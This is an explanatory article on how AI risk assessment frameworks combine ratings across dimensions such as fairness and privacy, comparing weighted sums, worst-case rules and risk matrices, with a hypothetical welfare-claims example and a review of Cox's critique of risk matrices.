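# Risk aggregation in AI risk assessment frameworks and its treatment of trade-offs

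## What risk aggregation is and where trade-offs enter

Risk aggregation is the step in an assessment that combines separate findings about a system into one rating or decision. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, these findings differ widely in kind and in severity. The system may make mistakes, treat some groups of people worse than others, leak personal data, confuse the staff who have to act on its output, or be vulnerable to attack. A public agency must still decide whether to buy the system, and a regulator with hundreds of systems to supervise must decide which to examine first. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written procedures for making such decisions from the findings, usually called risk assessment frameworks.

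A risk here is a possible harm together with its likelihood and severity. A risk dimension is one kind of harm or failing that assessors rate separately, such as unfairness or loss of privacy. An aggregation rule turns the ratings of several dimensions into one rating or decision, and a weight is a number in the rule that sets how much a dimension counts. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, IBM researchers Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022) list five dimensions for which metrics already exist: performance, fairness, privacy, robustness against attack, and explainability. They expect people to want a summary figure as well, since risk assessors have long summarised risks and weighed one kind against another.

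### Two designs for one system

In a hypothetical case, a welfare agency wants software that selects benefit claims for an official to check by hand. Assessors have rated each of two possible designs on five dimensions, from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk).

| Dimension | What a high rating means | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The software flags sound claims and misses faulty ones | 2 | 3 |
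| Fairness | Some groups go to review more often than others with similar claims | 5 | 3 |
| Privacy | The software uses or exposes more personal data than the job needs | 2 | 3 |
| Transparency | Neither official nor claimant can find out why a claim came up | 2 | 3 |
| Security | Outsiders can tamper with the software or steal from it | 2 | 3 |

Design A scores well on four criteria but gets the worst possible score on fairness, perhaps because it flags claimants with foreign-sounding names several times as often as other people whose claims look the same. Design B gets a middling score on every criterion. Which design an agency should prefer depends on the aggregation rule.

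One test, called dominance, needs no such rule. According to *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 British government manual, one option dominates another if it does at least as well on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. Design A has the lower risk on four dimensions and Design B has the lower risk on fairness, so neither dominates. The manual describes dominance as rare in practice, and a test on real AI models is consistent with this. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) took published scores for language models that are now old from two evaluation suites and removed every model that another model dominated. This never removed more than 48 percent of the candidates. To choose one option from those that remain, an assessor must also decide whether, and how far, lower risk on one dimension can make up for higher risk on another.

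### Four places where assessors combine things

Aggregation in the narrow sense combines one dimension with another. Assessors also combine likelihood with severity, risks with safeguards, and risks with benefits. Any of these steps can allow one factor to offset another.

Rating a single risk means combining its likelihood and severity. Before Design A gets its 5 for fairness, somebody has to decide how to weigh a week's delay for many claimants against a lost home for a few. A common tool for this is the risk matrix, a table that assigns a rating to each pair of likelihood and severity levels. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can get the same rating. The number that goes into the aggregation rule therefore already includes a judgement about how many small harms equal a large one.

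Inherent risk is the risk before anyone adds new safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. Suppose the agency encrypts its files and has a second official recheck a sample of flagged claims. Assessors can credit each safeguard to the dimension it helps, so that encryption lowers the privacy and security risk ratings and rechecking lowers the fairness risk rating. Alternatively, they can subtract points from the overall risk score for each safeguard. Encryption then offsets unfair flagging in the score, although it does nothing for the people whom the software flags unfairly.

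Whether benefits can offset risks is a separate question from whether good performance in one area can offset poor performance in another. An agency could accept some risk because the software may recover money or speed up payment to honest claimants, but still refuse to let good privacy make up for poor fairness. It could also let privacy make up for fairness but refuse to accept more risk in return for benefits.

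### How trade-offs arise

A trade-off is a choice in which lowering the risk on one dimension raises it on another, or gives up a benefit. Many trade-offs involve the model's accuracy. Suppose the agency trains its software on ten years of past checks, and its inspectors used to check one district harder than the rest, so they found more faulty claims there. A model learns to flag that district when it learns to predict the old records, and the more accurately it predicts them, the more strongly it reproduces the inspectors' bias. If the engineers remove all the data that reveals the district, measured accuracy drops. A larger model that picks up finer patterns may predict even better, but the official may then be unable to explain plainly to a claimant why his claim was flagged.

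Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, offer a general account of such conflicts. On their reading each aim is a requirement that the model's behaviour hold steady under a particular kind of change:

- For fairness, the behaviour should stay the same when a protected attribute such as sex changes.
- For privacy, it should stay nearly the same when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
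- For robustness, it should hold up when the population or the setting shifts.
- For explainability, the output should ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones in a way people can follow.

A model can improve its accuracy on the original data by using any correlation that helps prediction, including correlations that the other aims rule out. This explains some well-known trade-offs. Engineers who add noise to protect privacy also obscure useful signal, and if accuracy drops mainly for a protected group, the system becomes less fair.

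Not all of these conflicts are permanent. Binkyte and colleagues argue that a causal model, a map of which factors cause which outcomes, would let designers block only the routes they consider unacceptable, such as the one from a claimant's name to a flag, and keep the rest. Their evidence is a rereading of published results and a simulation on synthetic data, which justifies searching for a better design but gives less reason to expect to find one. Steinle reports a similar claim from researchers who work on interpretable models, that the best-performing models for a task often include some that people can understand. But the same paper cites attacks in which outsiders used a model's explanations to obtain private information or copy the model, so better transparency can worsen privacy and security.

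If engineers could produce a Design C with a 2 on every dimension, it would dominate both A and B, and the agency wouldn't need to argue about rules. Looking for C first is therefore worthwhile. Whether engineers must accept a worse score on one dimension to improve another is a separate question from what a rule permits. The example doesn't show that Design A's good privacy required its unfairness. The engineers may just have been careless about fairness. A rule that lets good privacy make up for unfairness will do so in either case.

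### Putting unlike harms on one scale

A rating of 3 for privacy and a rating of 3 for fairness may not be comparable, because the harms differ in kind and may fall on different people. A leak can affect everyone in the database, while unfair flagging affects one group. Each dimension is also less definite than its rating suggests. Piorkowski and colleagues count more than 70 metrics for fairness alone, based on different views of fairness, so a system that does badly on one may do tolerably on another.

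Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for choosing between options that do well on different criteria, has long dealt with this problem. A 2024 supplement to the British Treasury's guidance on public spending, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, warns against combining scales directly, since one unit on one scale need not be worth one unit on another. Before anyone can decide how many units on one scale equal one unit on another, the units within each scale need a defined meaning.

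An ordinal scale gives the order of its levels (low, medium, high) but not the distance between them. A 5 for fairness is worse than a 4, but the step from 4 to 5 could be as large as the step from 1 to 2 or ten times larger. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Ratios still mean nothing, because the zero is arbitrary. *Multi-criteria analysis* points out that a score of 80 does not represent a performance five times as good as a score of 16. Ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal unless someone has shown that the steps are equal, and sums and products of ordinal ratings have further defects.

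To score the levels of a criterion, the British Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) recommends setting the least desirable level at 0 and the most desirable at 100, asking the people concerned which level lies halfway between them in value, and then repeating the question for each half. In its example of a crisis response centre, an improvement from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points of value, while an improvement from 180 to 200 adds about 10, because people want the extra calls less once the centre is fast. For the claims software, assessors would have to ask which rate of wrongful flags is halfway in badness between the best and worst rates they need to consider, which takes much more work than putting numerals beside five labels.

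### Compensatory and non-compensatory rules

A compensatory rule is one under which a low risk on one dimension can offset a high risk on another. The standard specimen is the weighted sum. With r₁ to r₅ for the ratings on five dimensions and w₁ to w₅ for their weights, which normally add up to 1, the overall risk R is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + w₄r₄ + w₅r₅

Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, a paper from the European Commission's research centre, work out what the weights in such a formula mean. If the rating on dimension j falls by one point, the total falls by wⱼ, and the rating on another dimension k has to rise by wⱼ/wₖ points to restore it. This ratio is the rule's trade-off rate between the two dimensions, and it is the same everywhere on the scale. If fairness has a weight of 0.4 and privacy a weight of 0.2, then one point less of fairness risk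 offsets two points more of privacy risk, whether the system was nearly safe or nearly as risky as possible before the change.

Munda and Nardo show that people who set weights go wrong when they ask how important each dimension is, as they commonly do, because the weights act as exchange rates, which depend on the units and range of the scales, while importance does not. For example, a sustainability index might treat a loss of one percentage point of protected species as worth 100 million euros of national income. If income is expressed per head instead, the same trade-off might be one percentage point for 100 euros per head. The weight on income then has to change a great deal, although nobody has changed their mind about how important income is.

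Multi-criteria analysis addresses this with swing weighting. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners to compare how much the move from worst to best matters on each criterion. A criterion that people would rank first by name alone, such as safety, can then get a small weight because the options hardly differ on it. This works when there are several options to compare. An AI risk assessment may cover only one system, and in that case whoever writes the scales has to decide in advance what 1 and 5 mean. If a 5 for transparency means that claimants get a vague letter and a 5 for fairness means that families lose their income, equal weights treat those outcomes as equally bad.

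Under a non-compensatory rule, low risks on other dimensions cannot offset a high risk on one. A lexicographic rule ranks the dimensions by priority and uses the second only to break ties on the first. Outranking methods compare options in pairs, and one option beats another if it does better on enough of the important criteria and is not significantly worse on any. Two simpler approaches are the maximum rule, which sets the overall rating equal to the worst rating on any dimension, and the threshold, which triggers a duty or a halt when one dimension reaches a set level, regardless of the others. Compensatory and non-compensatory rules can also be combined. The Government Analysis Function mentions setting an absolute minimum on each criterion, removing options that miss any of them, and using a weighted sum to choose among the rest, which allows compensation only between options that meet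 every minimum.

The methodological literature does not treat either family as correct for every purpose. According to the British manual *Multi-criteria analysis*, most public decisions admit trade-offs between criteria, but some may not, perhaps where ethical issues are central. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) likewise advises that a non-compensatory logic may be necessary when the goals are equally legitimate and the dimensions very different. Fairness and privacy in a welfare system seem to fit both descriptions. Munda and Nardo argue on mathematical grounds that weights can express importance only under a non-compensatory rule. However, the British manual found that such techniques are in general not very effective at telling real options apart, which an agency choosing between two designs needs to do.

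### Four questions for any rule

To see how any agency's rule treats trade-offs, a reader can ask whether one dimension can offset another, at what rate, who sets the rate, and whether the rate changes with the application context, meaning the purpose, the setting and the people affected.

The exchange rate between criteria may be hard to see. Equal weights are still weights, as the OECD points out, and weighting items equally can weight their categories unequally. If a questionnaire has six items on security and two on fairness and adds them all, security counts three times as much. A fixed rate also assumes what the Government Analysis Function calls mutual preferential independence, which means that the exchange between two criteria does not depend on the level of a third. An answer of "it depends" is a sign that this assumption fails. An official might well give that answer about transparency,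 since claimants have less need of an explanation when the software is almost never wrong.

Small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* gives an example in which Option A leads Option C by 85 points to 78.5. If the weight of one criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent and two others fall by five percentage points each, C leads by 83 to 82.5. So it matters whose judgement the weights express. The Government Analysis Function separates two roles. Subject experts report how well each option performs, and the people with a stake in the decision state their preferences. A security engineer can estimate how likely a break-in is, but that knowledge gives them no special authority to decide how much unfairness to accept for a more secure system. Anyone who writes fixed weights into a framework makes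 that decision for everyone who later uses it.

Piorkowski and colleagues hold that a summary figure should change when a particular use makes one of its components more important. Transparency, for example, matters more in some uses than in others. Steinle argues that explanations are valuable to the extent that the people around a system are cooperative, because an adversary can exploit them. With the claims software, honest claimants need reasons in order to contest a flag, but a fraudster could use the same reasons to avoid one. Software that only sorts the agency's incoming post would hardly raise either concern. In some settings, no gain on one component can make up for a failure on another. Steinle gives the example of a system that detects intruders on a network, where an alarm that comes too late is useless, however accurate it is.

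## What a comparison of twelve frameworks found

*A global scale comparison of risk aggregation in AI assessment frameworks* (Schmitz, Mock et al., 2024) compares how twelve frameworks from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes combine different risks, and what room they leave for trade-offs. The researchers, mostly from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German institute for applied AI research, call their comparison a snapshot. It appeared in the journal *AI and Ethics* in May 2024, so it describes the frameworks as they stood more than two years ago.

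### How the authors chose and read the frameworks

The comparison drew candidates from the OECD's database of AI policies, limited to countries, plus the EU, with at least five laws, directives or other policies on new technologies. Further frameworks came from earlier reviews and from keyword searches of the websites of the European Commission, Parliament and Council. The comparison excluded company documents, purely academic proposals, and any list of principles or questions that came without a way to evaluate the answers. All twelve frameworks therefore give at least some direction on combining risks, and where they give little, the excluded questionnaires probably give even less. Excluding company documents also removed the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers (the companies that build the most capable models), which rely on thresholds.

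Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, had already surveyed sixteen frameworks, found through a search in November 2022. Several of their results bear on aggregation, though it wasn't their subject. Thirteen of the sixteen frameworks set out a procedure, and all thirteen depend on questionnaires, so the ratings rest largely on the assessor's judgement. Only five sort their questions by principle, such as fairness or privacy. The others may not give an assessor separate fairness and privacy ratings to compare. Eleven frameworks name their guiding principles, and only five of those include contestability, which is people's ability to challenge a decision. A dimension that no question covers has, in effect, a weight of zero. Only two of the sixteen address the risks that safeguards create or leave behind. If noise added to protect privacy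 made the claims software less fair, most of these frameworks would give the assessor no obvious place to record it.

Neither Xia and colleagues nor the legal scholar Kaminski, who compared American and European risk regulation, had gone through the aggregation rules framework by framework. Schmitz and colleagues did so by recording four characteristics of each:

- Notion of risk: whether risk means only harm or also takes in benefits, and how much risk the framework permits.
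- Application context: whether the purpose and setting of a system change the way its risk dimensions combine, or only the ratings that go in.
- Quantification: whether assessors assign numbers, and whether these come from things they can count, such as the people affected, or from labels on a scale.
- Guidance on aggregation: whether there is a detailed procedure, such as a formula with weights, or only a recommendation to combine the findings at the end.

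They then examined five frameworks in depth: the criticality pyramid of Germany's Data Ethics Commission, the Alan Turing Institute's proposal on human rights and democracy, the VCIO model (which scores how far a system complies with a set of values), the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST, and Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog. Most of the authors work at the institute that produced the catalogue, which could bias their comparison of it with the others.

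### Three rules, and no adjustment for context

Only three quantitative aggregation rules appear in the twelve frameworks, spread over four of them. The German pyramid and the Turing Institute's proposal take the worst rating on any dimension. The VCIO model averages the scores, and Canada's assessment tool for government departments adds some sets of scores and subtracts others. The choice of rule can change which design looks safer. Of the two designs for the welfare agency's software, Design A has a worst rating of 5 and an average of 2.6, while Design B has a worst rating of 3 and an average of 3.0. Design B therefore looks safer if the worst rating is used, and Design A looks safer if the scores are averaged.

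None of the four frameworks changes how it combines dimensions according to what the system is for. The frameworks that do let the application decide how to weigh the dimensions give only high-level guidance on doing so. Canada's tool comes closest to a mixture, because it scores the context and adds those points to the total. But adding the same points to every design for a given use doesn't change how the dimensions trade off against each other. In a simplified version, software for benefit claims might get 4 points for its context and software for sorting post none. Designs with the ratings of A and B would then total 17 and 19 points for benefit claims, and 13 and 15 for post. Design A scores two points lower in both cases, and one point less of privacy risk still cancels one point more of unfairness, so fairness counts no more for benefit claims than for post.

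Half of the twelve frameworks guide assessors towards assigning numbers to at least some risks, and four use qualitative scales throughout. Most of the numbers stand for qualitative labels. Canada's tool, for instance, gives 1 point for "little to no" impact on people's rights and 2 for a "moderate" one, which makes the scale ordinal. A few frameworks use measures that assessors can count or test, such as the number of people whose rights are at stake or how thoroughly the data have been anonymised. Schmitz and colleagues point out that scores on qualitative scales depend on self-assessment and that countable measures can oversimplify. Piorkowski and colleagues warn that merging several metrics into one score for a single dimension, the way a course grade merges assignments and tests, can hide critical information before anyone compares dimensions such as fairness and privacy.

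The frameworks also differ on the purpose of risk assessment. Only NIST's includes benefits in its notion of risk. The sample has as many frameworks that aim to minimise risk as frameworks that accept high risk for the sake of benefits. Frameworks that direct assessors to analyse benefits also tend to allow trade-offs. Two agencies could therefore follow their own frameworks correctly and give a system identical ratings, but make opposite decisions about it.

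### What a fixed rule gains and loses

Under a fixed rule, two assessors who enter the same ratings get the same result, so a regulator can compare hundreds of systems without anyone having to argue about priorities each time. Schmitz and colleagues place the VCIO model near the fixed-rule end of a range and Fraunhofer's catalogue at the other end. An assessor using the catalogue selects metrics and argues that they suit the particular application, which takes far more effort and leaves more room for personal judgement.

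Their example of what a fixed rule misses is transparency. At a charging station for electric cars, a sticker saying that an AI model estimates the charging time may be enough, and a metric could cover the sticker's size, colour and position. A system that helps doctors classify strokes from scans needs at least detailed documentation of where it works and where it doesn't. The length of that documentation is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether a doctor can use it. A single transparency standard would be too strict for the charging station or too lax for the hospital.

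A fixed rule can still take context into account through the ratings. If assessors rate transparency by the harm that a lack of it would do in the particular use, they might give the charging station a 1 and the stroke system a 5, and equal weights will then do little damage. Schmitz and colleagues accept that context can affect the result this way under the maximum rule. But much of the weighing then happens within the individual ratings, where outsiders can't see it. Assessors with different priorities will also give different ratings, so the fixed rule loses part of the comparability it was meant to provide. And under the maximum rule, no context can justify accepting a high rating on one dimension.

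None of the frameworks in this sample had a context-sensitive formula, but four frameworks are too few to show that one is impossible. Some newer proposals rework the same rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), rates up to twelve dimensions from 1 to 3 and averages those that apply. One rating of 3 among eleven ratings of 1 gives an average of about 1.17, close to the bottom of the scale, so the scheme also uses the highest single score in setting the final risk tier. Leaving out dimensions that don't apply is a crude adjustment for context. If only six apply, each counts for a sixth of the average instead of a twelfth, but a one-point rise in one still offsets a one-point fall in another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes the highest risk level across scenarios,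 explicitly to keep averaging from diluting it. *AURA* (2025), also for agents, takes more account of context by charting which pairs of context and dimension become risky together. This responds to a complaint by Xia and colleagues that many frameworks list their questions without considering how the questions depend on each other.

### A profile for each kind of use

Schmitz and colleagues want to recover some of the fit without losing all of the comparability. They use safety engineering's distinction between a technical failure and the harm it may cause. With the claims software, the failure is that the model flags one group too often, and the harm is that a family waits months for its money. A second official who rechecks the flags can keep the failure from causing the harm. People who know the welfare system can judge the harm without examining how the model works. The failure depends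 on the data and the type of model, and engineers in quite different sectors may run into the same one.

The paper therefore proposes dividing the work. For each kind of use, a team of ethical, legal and domain experts would write a profile stating how much each dimension matters, perhaps starting from the list of high-risk uses in the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. Benefits could be one of the dimensions, since a medical benefit may justify trade-offs that a purely commercial one does not. Technical experts would standardise lists of risk sources, metrics and tests for each type of model or function, whatever the sector. Assessors would weight the test results according to the profile, but could depart from it if they gave reasons.

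Two invented profiles, A and B, show how this would work. The table assumes that two designs are available for each use, one with A's ratings and one with B's.

| Use of the software | Weight on fairness | Weight on each other dimension | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting benefit claims for checks | 0.40 | 0.15 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Sorting incoming post | 0.10 | 0.225 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

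Design B has the lower risk for benefit claims and Design A for post, which seems sensible. If w is the weight on fairness and the other four dimensions share the rest equally, Design A's overall risk is 2 + 3w, while Design B's is always 3. Design A therefore has the lower risk when w is below one third, and Design B when it is above.

The proposal is ambiguous, however, because it describes a profile both as a set of fixed weights and as the level of protection that each dimension requires. Under the weights in the table, a design with a 5 for fairness and a 1 for everything else would score 2.6 for benefit claims and beat Design B, however unfairly it treated people. A required level of protection for fairness could rule that design out. The proposal's medical example seems to need such a limit. In it, a change to image-processing software could be acceptable even if it helps some groups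 of users much more than others, provided that reliability doesn't get worse for any group. A weighted sum of overall reliability and fairness can't represent that condition.

The two halves of the work also depend on each other more than the division suggests. Weights determine how much a point on one scale counts relative to a point on another, so the domain experts can't settle on 0.40 for fairness until someone has defined the scales. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted formula for particular applications needs further research. They still recommended that the European standards bodies, which were then preparing ten standards to support the AI Act, include an aggregation scheme in the conformity assessment standard and apply it consistently in the other nine.

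Part of the idea has since appeared in a published standard. In November 2025, a German consortium that included Fraunhofer IAIS presented a voluntary quality standard for AI systems below the AI Act's high-risk level. According to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), an announcement by VDE, the engineering association that took part, the standard has six quality dimensions, and an analysis of protection needs determines which requirements to focus on in a given context. The final report shows how far the system complies and where it could improve. The announcement mentions no formula for combining the six dimensions, so context appears to determine which requirements get attention, not how much a gain in one dimension can offset a loss in another.

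### Who would set the weights

The proposed team includes ethicists, lawyers and domain experts, but Schmitz and colleagues don't mention benefit claimants or patients. That is a serious omission, since the Government Analysis Function leaves preferences to the people with a stake in the decision. The weights also have to be fairly precise. Design A scores 2.9 and wins with a fairness weight of 0.30, but scores 3.05 and loses with a weight of 0.35, so two reasonable committees could easily choose different designs.

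*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) argues instead that weights and aggregation rules depend on the context and the designer. It proposes that designers declare and justify their choices in a standard format, so that oversight bodies can audit the trade-offs across providers and over time. This is easier than writing a profile for every use. But the supplier of Design A would have a reason to keep the fairness weight below a third, and disclosure helps only if an auditor is willing to reject that weight and has some basis for doing so. The two ideas work better together, because a published profile would give the auditor that basis.

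Weights agreed today may not suit people later. Schmitz and colleagues cite economic research which found that people's willingness to take risks changes over their lives and that shocks such as economic crises can affect it. A profile would therefore need a date and a revision procedure.

### Models without a fixed purpose

A profile is drawn up for a particular use, but a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can both draft letters and help to diagnose patients, and its developer can't know all the uses in advance. Schmitz and colleagues recognise that their proposal doesn't cover this case. They expect the main methods for such models to be tests of dangerous capabilities and adversarial testing. They call these tests only one layer of an assessment, because whether a risk of harm exists depends on the application. They leave open how to combine the results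 for different capabilities into an overall evaluation.

Some of the same researchers (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) set out how to assess the trustworthiness of an application built on a foundation model. An application has a purpose, so a profile could apply. This is useful to a hospital or a welfare agency, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the model itself.

One later proposal does without a use case altogether. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores models for the code of practice under the AI Act and combines a safety score s with a published index of capability c:

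score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher score is better. The score depends only on the model's tendency to behave harmfully at w = 0, and only on its lack of capability at w = 1. A capable and fairly safe model might have s = 80 and c = 50, and a weak and less safe one s = 60 and c = 20. The capable model leads by 80 to 60 at w = 0, but the weak model leads by about 69 to 63 at w = 0.5, and the order changes at a w of about 0.38. Capability stands in for the damage a model could do in uses that nobody has listed, and w, the dashboard setting, determines the rate at which weakness makes up for poor safety. The pipeline also offers a choice between mean and worst-case scoring. Worst-case scoring takes the lowest score for each test item but then averages those scores across a cluster of items, so good results on some items can still offset bad ones on others.

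Comparisons since 2024 have mostly addressed other questions. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) compares the approaches of the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) rates instruments such as NIST's framework and the AI Act on how well they support independent assurance. Others cover the company documents that Schmitz and colleagues left out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) evaluates them against a set of criteria, and *Safety frameworks and standards* compares them with international standards for risk management. It finds that the companies often do not state how they define risk, why they chose their thresholds, or how they translate test results into severity and likelihood. Without that translation, an assessor has no common scale for comparing one dangerous capability with another.

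## Combining likelihood and severity in a risk matrix

A risk matrix is the usual way to put unlike risks on a common scale. An assessor chooses a likelihood level and a severity level, and either reads a rating from the cell where the two meet or multiplies the two numbers. Assessors normally rate each risk separately, before any rule combines the dimensions. For instance, Australia's assessment tool for government uses a matrix for each dimension.

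### How a matrix works

Koessler and Schuett (2023) explain in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* how a company trying to build human-level AI could set up a matrix for catastrophic risks. The company defines three to five levels each of likelihood and consequence, and sets a time horizon for the likelihood, such as the next year. It may need to define the consequence levels differently for each type of risk, for example by sums of money for financial risks and by the number of people affected for health risks. The company then gives every cell a priority and can attach rules to the priorities, such as a duty to treat any risk at the top of both scales.

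*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) gives example definitions for the ends of five-level likelihood and severity scales. Likelihood 1 is a chance under 1 percent and likelihood 5 a chance over 90 percent. Severity 1 is a mild inconvenience to the user, while severity 5 is a death or financial damage above $10 million. The score is likelihood times severity, so it runs from 1 to 25.

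Suppose the welfare agency's software has a 95 percent chance of causing a mild inconvenience, which the agency values at $100, and a 0.95 percent chance of causing a loss of just over $10 million. Both risks score 5 (5 × 1 for the inconvenience and 1 × 5 for the large loss), but their expected losses are $95 and about $95,000. The "under 1 percent" category also includes a chance of one in a million. At that probability, the large loss has an expected loss of about $10, and the inconvenience is the bigger risk. Two risks with the same score can therefore have very different expected losses, and either one can be larger.

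The score lets low likelihood make up for high severity. Expected loss does too, so this isn't a flaw in itself, but the rate is very different. A harm 100,000 times as severe as the inconvenience has the same expected loss only if it is 100,000 times less likely. In this example, the two get the same score when the more severe harm is only a hundred times less likely.

The definition of severity 5 sets another exchange rate by treating a death and a loss of $10 million as equally severe. It also has no upper limit, so one death and a thousand deaths both score 5. Koessler and Schuett point out that there is no single correct way to decide which consequences are equally severe or how much weight to give likelihood relative to consequence.

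### Arithmetic on ordinal levels

Likelihood and severity levels are usually ordinal, so multiplying them gives a ranking that depends on which numbers the organisation assigns to the levels. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, a risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5 and ranks below a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3, which scores 6. If the same levels are numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, their order is unchanged, but the first risk scores 16 and the second scores 8, so the first ranks higher. The doubling numbers may be the better choice, because the steps in severity from a mild inconvenience to a death are not equal.

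Adding the results causes further problems. Koessler and Schuett warn that two risks in the lowest priority class don't necessarily matter as much as one risk in the class above. They also note that the rating depends on how finely the assessor describes a risk. With the definitions above, a 4 percent chance of a death has a likelihood of at least 2 and a score of at least 10. If the assessor divides it into five causes with a chance of 0.8 percent each, every cause scores 5. The split cuts the result by at least half if the assessor takes the highest score, but can raise it from 10 to 25 if the assessor adds the scores. Koessler and Schuett propose describing all risks at the same level of detail, but an assessor who wants a low rating has a reason not to do this.

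The boundaries between levels also distort how a matrix rates safeguards. According to Pickering's *Risk matrices*, organisations use matrices to rank hazards, to justify proposals, and to re-rate a risk after adding a control to show that the control works. A safeguard that lowers the chance of a death from 1.1 to 0.9 percent moves the risk down a likelihood level and cuts the score from at least 10 to 5. One that lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.001 percent does far more good but leaves the score at 5.

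### Cox's results

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is a mathematical one from Tony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he asked when a matrix ranks risks in the same order as the quantity it is supposed to approximate. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument, in which probability and impact are each a number from 0 to 1 and risk is their product. In the simplest case, probability and impact are independent and every value of each is equally likely.

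A simple risk matrix might have two levels each for likelihood and severity, divided at 0.5. A risk is high if both values are above 0.5, low if both are below, and medium otherwise. The first problem with this matrix is poor resolution. It cannot rank two risks that fall into the same cell, and an assessor who guesses which is greater will be right half the time.

The second problem is that the matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. A risk with probability 0.45 and impact 0.95 is rated medium, while a risk with both at 0.55 is rated high, even though the product of probability and impact is about 0.43 for the first and only about 0.30 for the second. An agency that deals with high risks first would start with the smaller risk.

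The errors can get worse when probability and impact are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms are rarer. Suppose that impact always equals 0.75 minus probability. A risk with both values at 0.375 is rated low and has a product of about 0.14, while a risk with probability 0.10 and impact 0.65 is rated medium and has a product of 0.065. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so the matrix always ranks such a pair in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. This is an extreme case, and Cox claims only that matrices can do worse than chance under negative correlation, not that they often do. But Eight to Late calls such correlations quite common, because many situations mix frequent small harms with rare large ones. Software that often delays payments and very occasionally causes a family to lose its home would fit that pattern.

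Cox then worked out which matrices avoid the worst errors. He set three conditions:

- Weak consistency: every risk in the top class (red) is larger than every risk in the bottom class (green).
- Betweenness: a small rise in probability and impact can't move a risk from green to red without passing through an intermediate class.
- Consistent colouring: cells that contain risks of the same size get the same colour, as far as the red and green classes are concerned.

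Weak consistency alone rules out a red cell next to a green one. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, since a higher impact must go with a lower probability. Where such a curve crosses the border between a green cell and a red one, some points in the green cell lie above it and some in the red cell lie below it, so part of the green cell is riskier than part of the red one. Only one colouring of a 3×3 or 4×4 matrix with three colours meets all three conditions. The bottom row and the left column are green, the top right corner is red (one cell in the smaller matrix and four in the larger) and everything else is yellow.

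Even this matrix can misplace yellow risks. Its bottom row is also green, so a harm at the lowest likelihood level gets the lowest rating, however severe it is. That is reasonable on Cox's scale, where impact can't exceed 1 and a low probability keeps the product small, but it suits catastrophes with no obvious upper limit poorly. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies give consequence more weight than likelihood when rating such risks. In their example, a "global" harm at the third-highest likelihood would get top priority, while a "major" harm, two levels less severe, would get only second priority even at the highest likelihood. An example matrix they reproduce from an international standard favours likelihood instead.

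Cox's results also assume that risk is the product of two single numbers. In the discussion under the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected that probability and impact are both distributions. His programme defined the five levels of each scale in engineering terms for each class of risk and had a board review the data. The article's author agreed that such a programme can justify this effort, and that Cox's rules apply to the less demanding method most projects use.

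### Why organisations still use matrices

Risk practitioners value matrices for their speed. Julian Talbot (2018) finds them very effective for getting timely results in workshops and for presenting data, though he accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies adopt them because they are easy to use and let staff present quite different risks to managers and auditors in one picture.

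Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10 percent. Julian Talbot replied that the only table of consequences in Cox's paper is a poor example and that the paper doesn't properly describe the likelihood levels. Better descriptions would help assessors choose the right cell, but they wouldn't fix the reversed rankings in the examples above, where every risk is already in its correct cell.

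A stronger defence is that nobody knows the probabilities of many AI risks, so assessors can't produce the exact ranking that Cox uses as his standard. For rare and very uncertain harms, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing likelihood with vulnerability, meaning how exposed a system is given the controls in place. Assessors can examine controls, but they may only be able to guess at the chance of an attack. However, a weakness nobody tries to exploit can then get the same rating as one attacked daily.

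Cox found little research that had rigorously tested whether risk matrices lead to better decisions than the alternatives, and the case for them rests mostly on convenience and professional experience. They seem defensible for starting a discussion and for separating obviously high risks from obviously low ones, but no decision should depend on the difference between a 5 and a 6 on a 25-point scale.

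### Disagreement between raters

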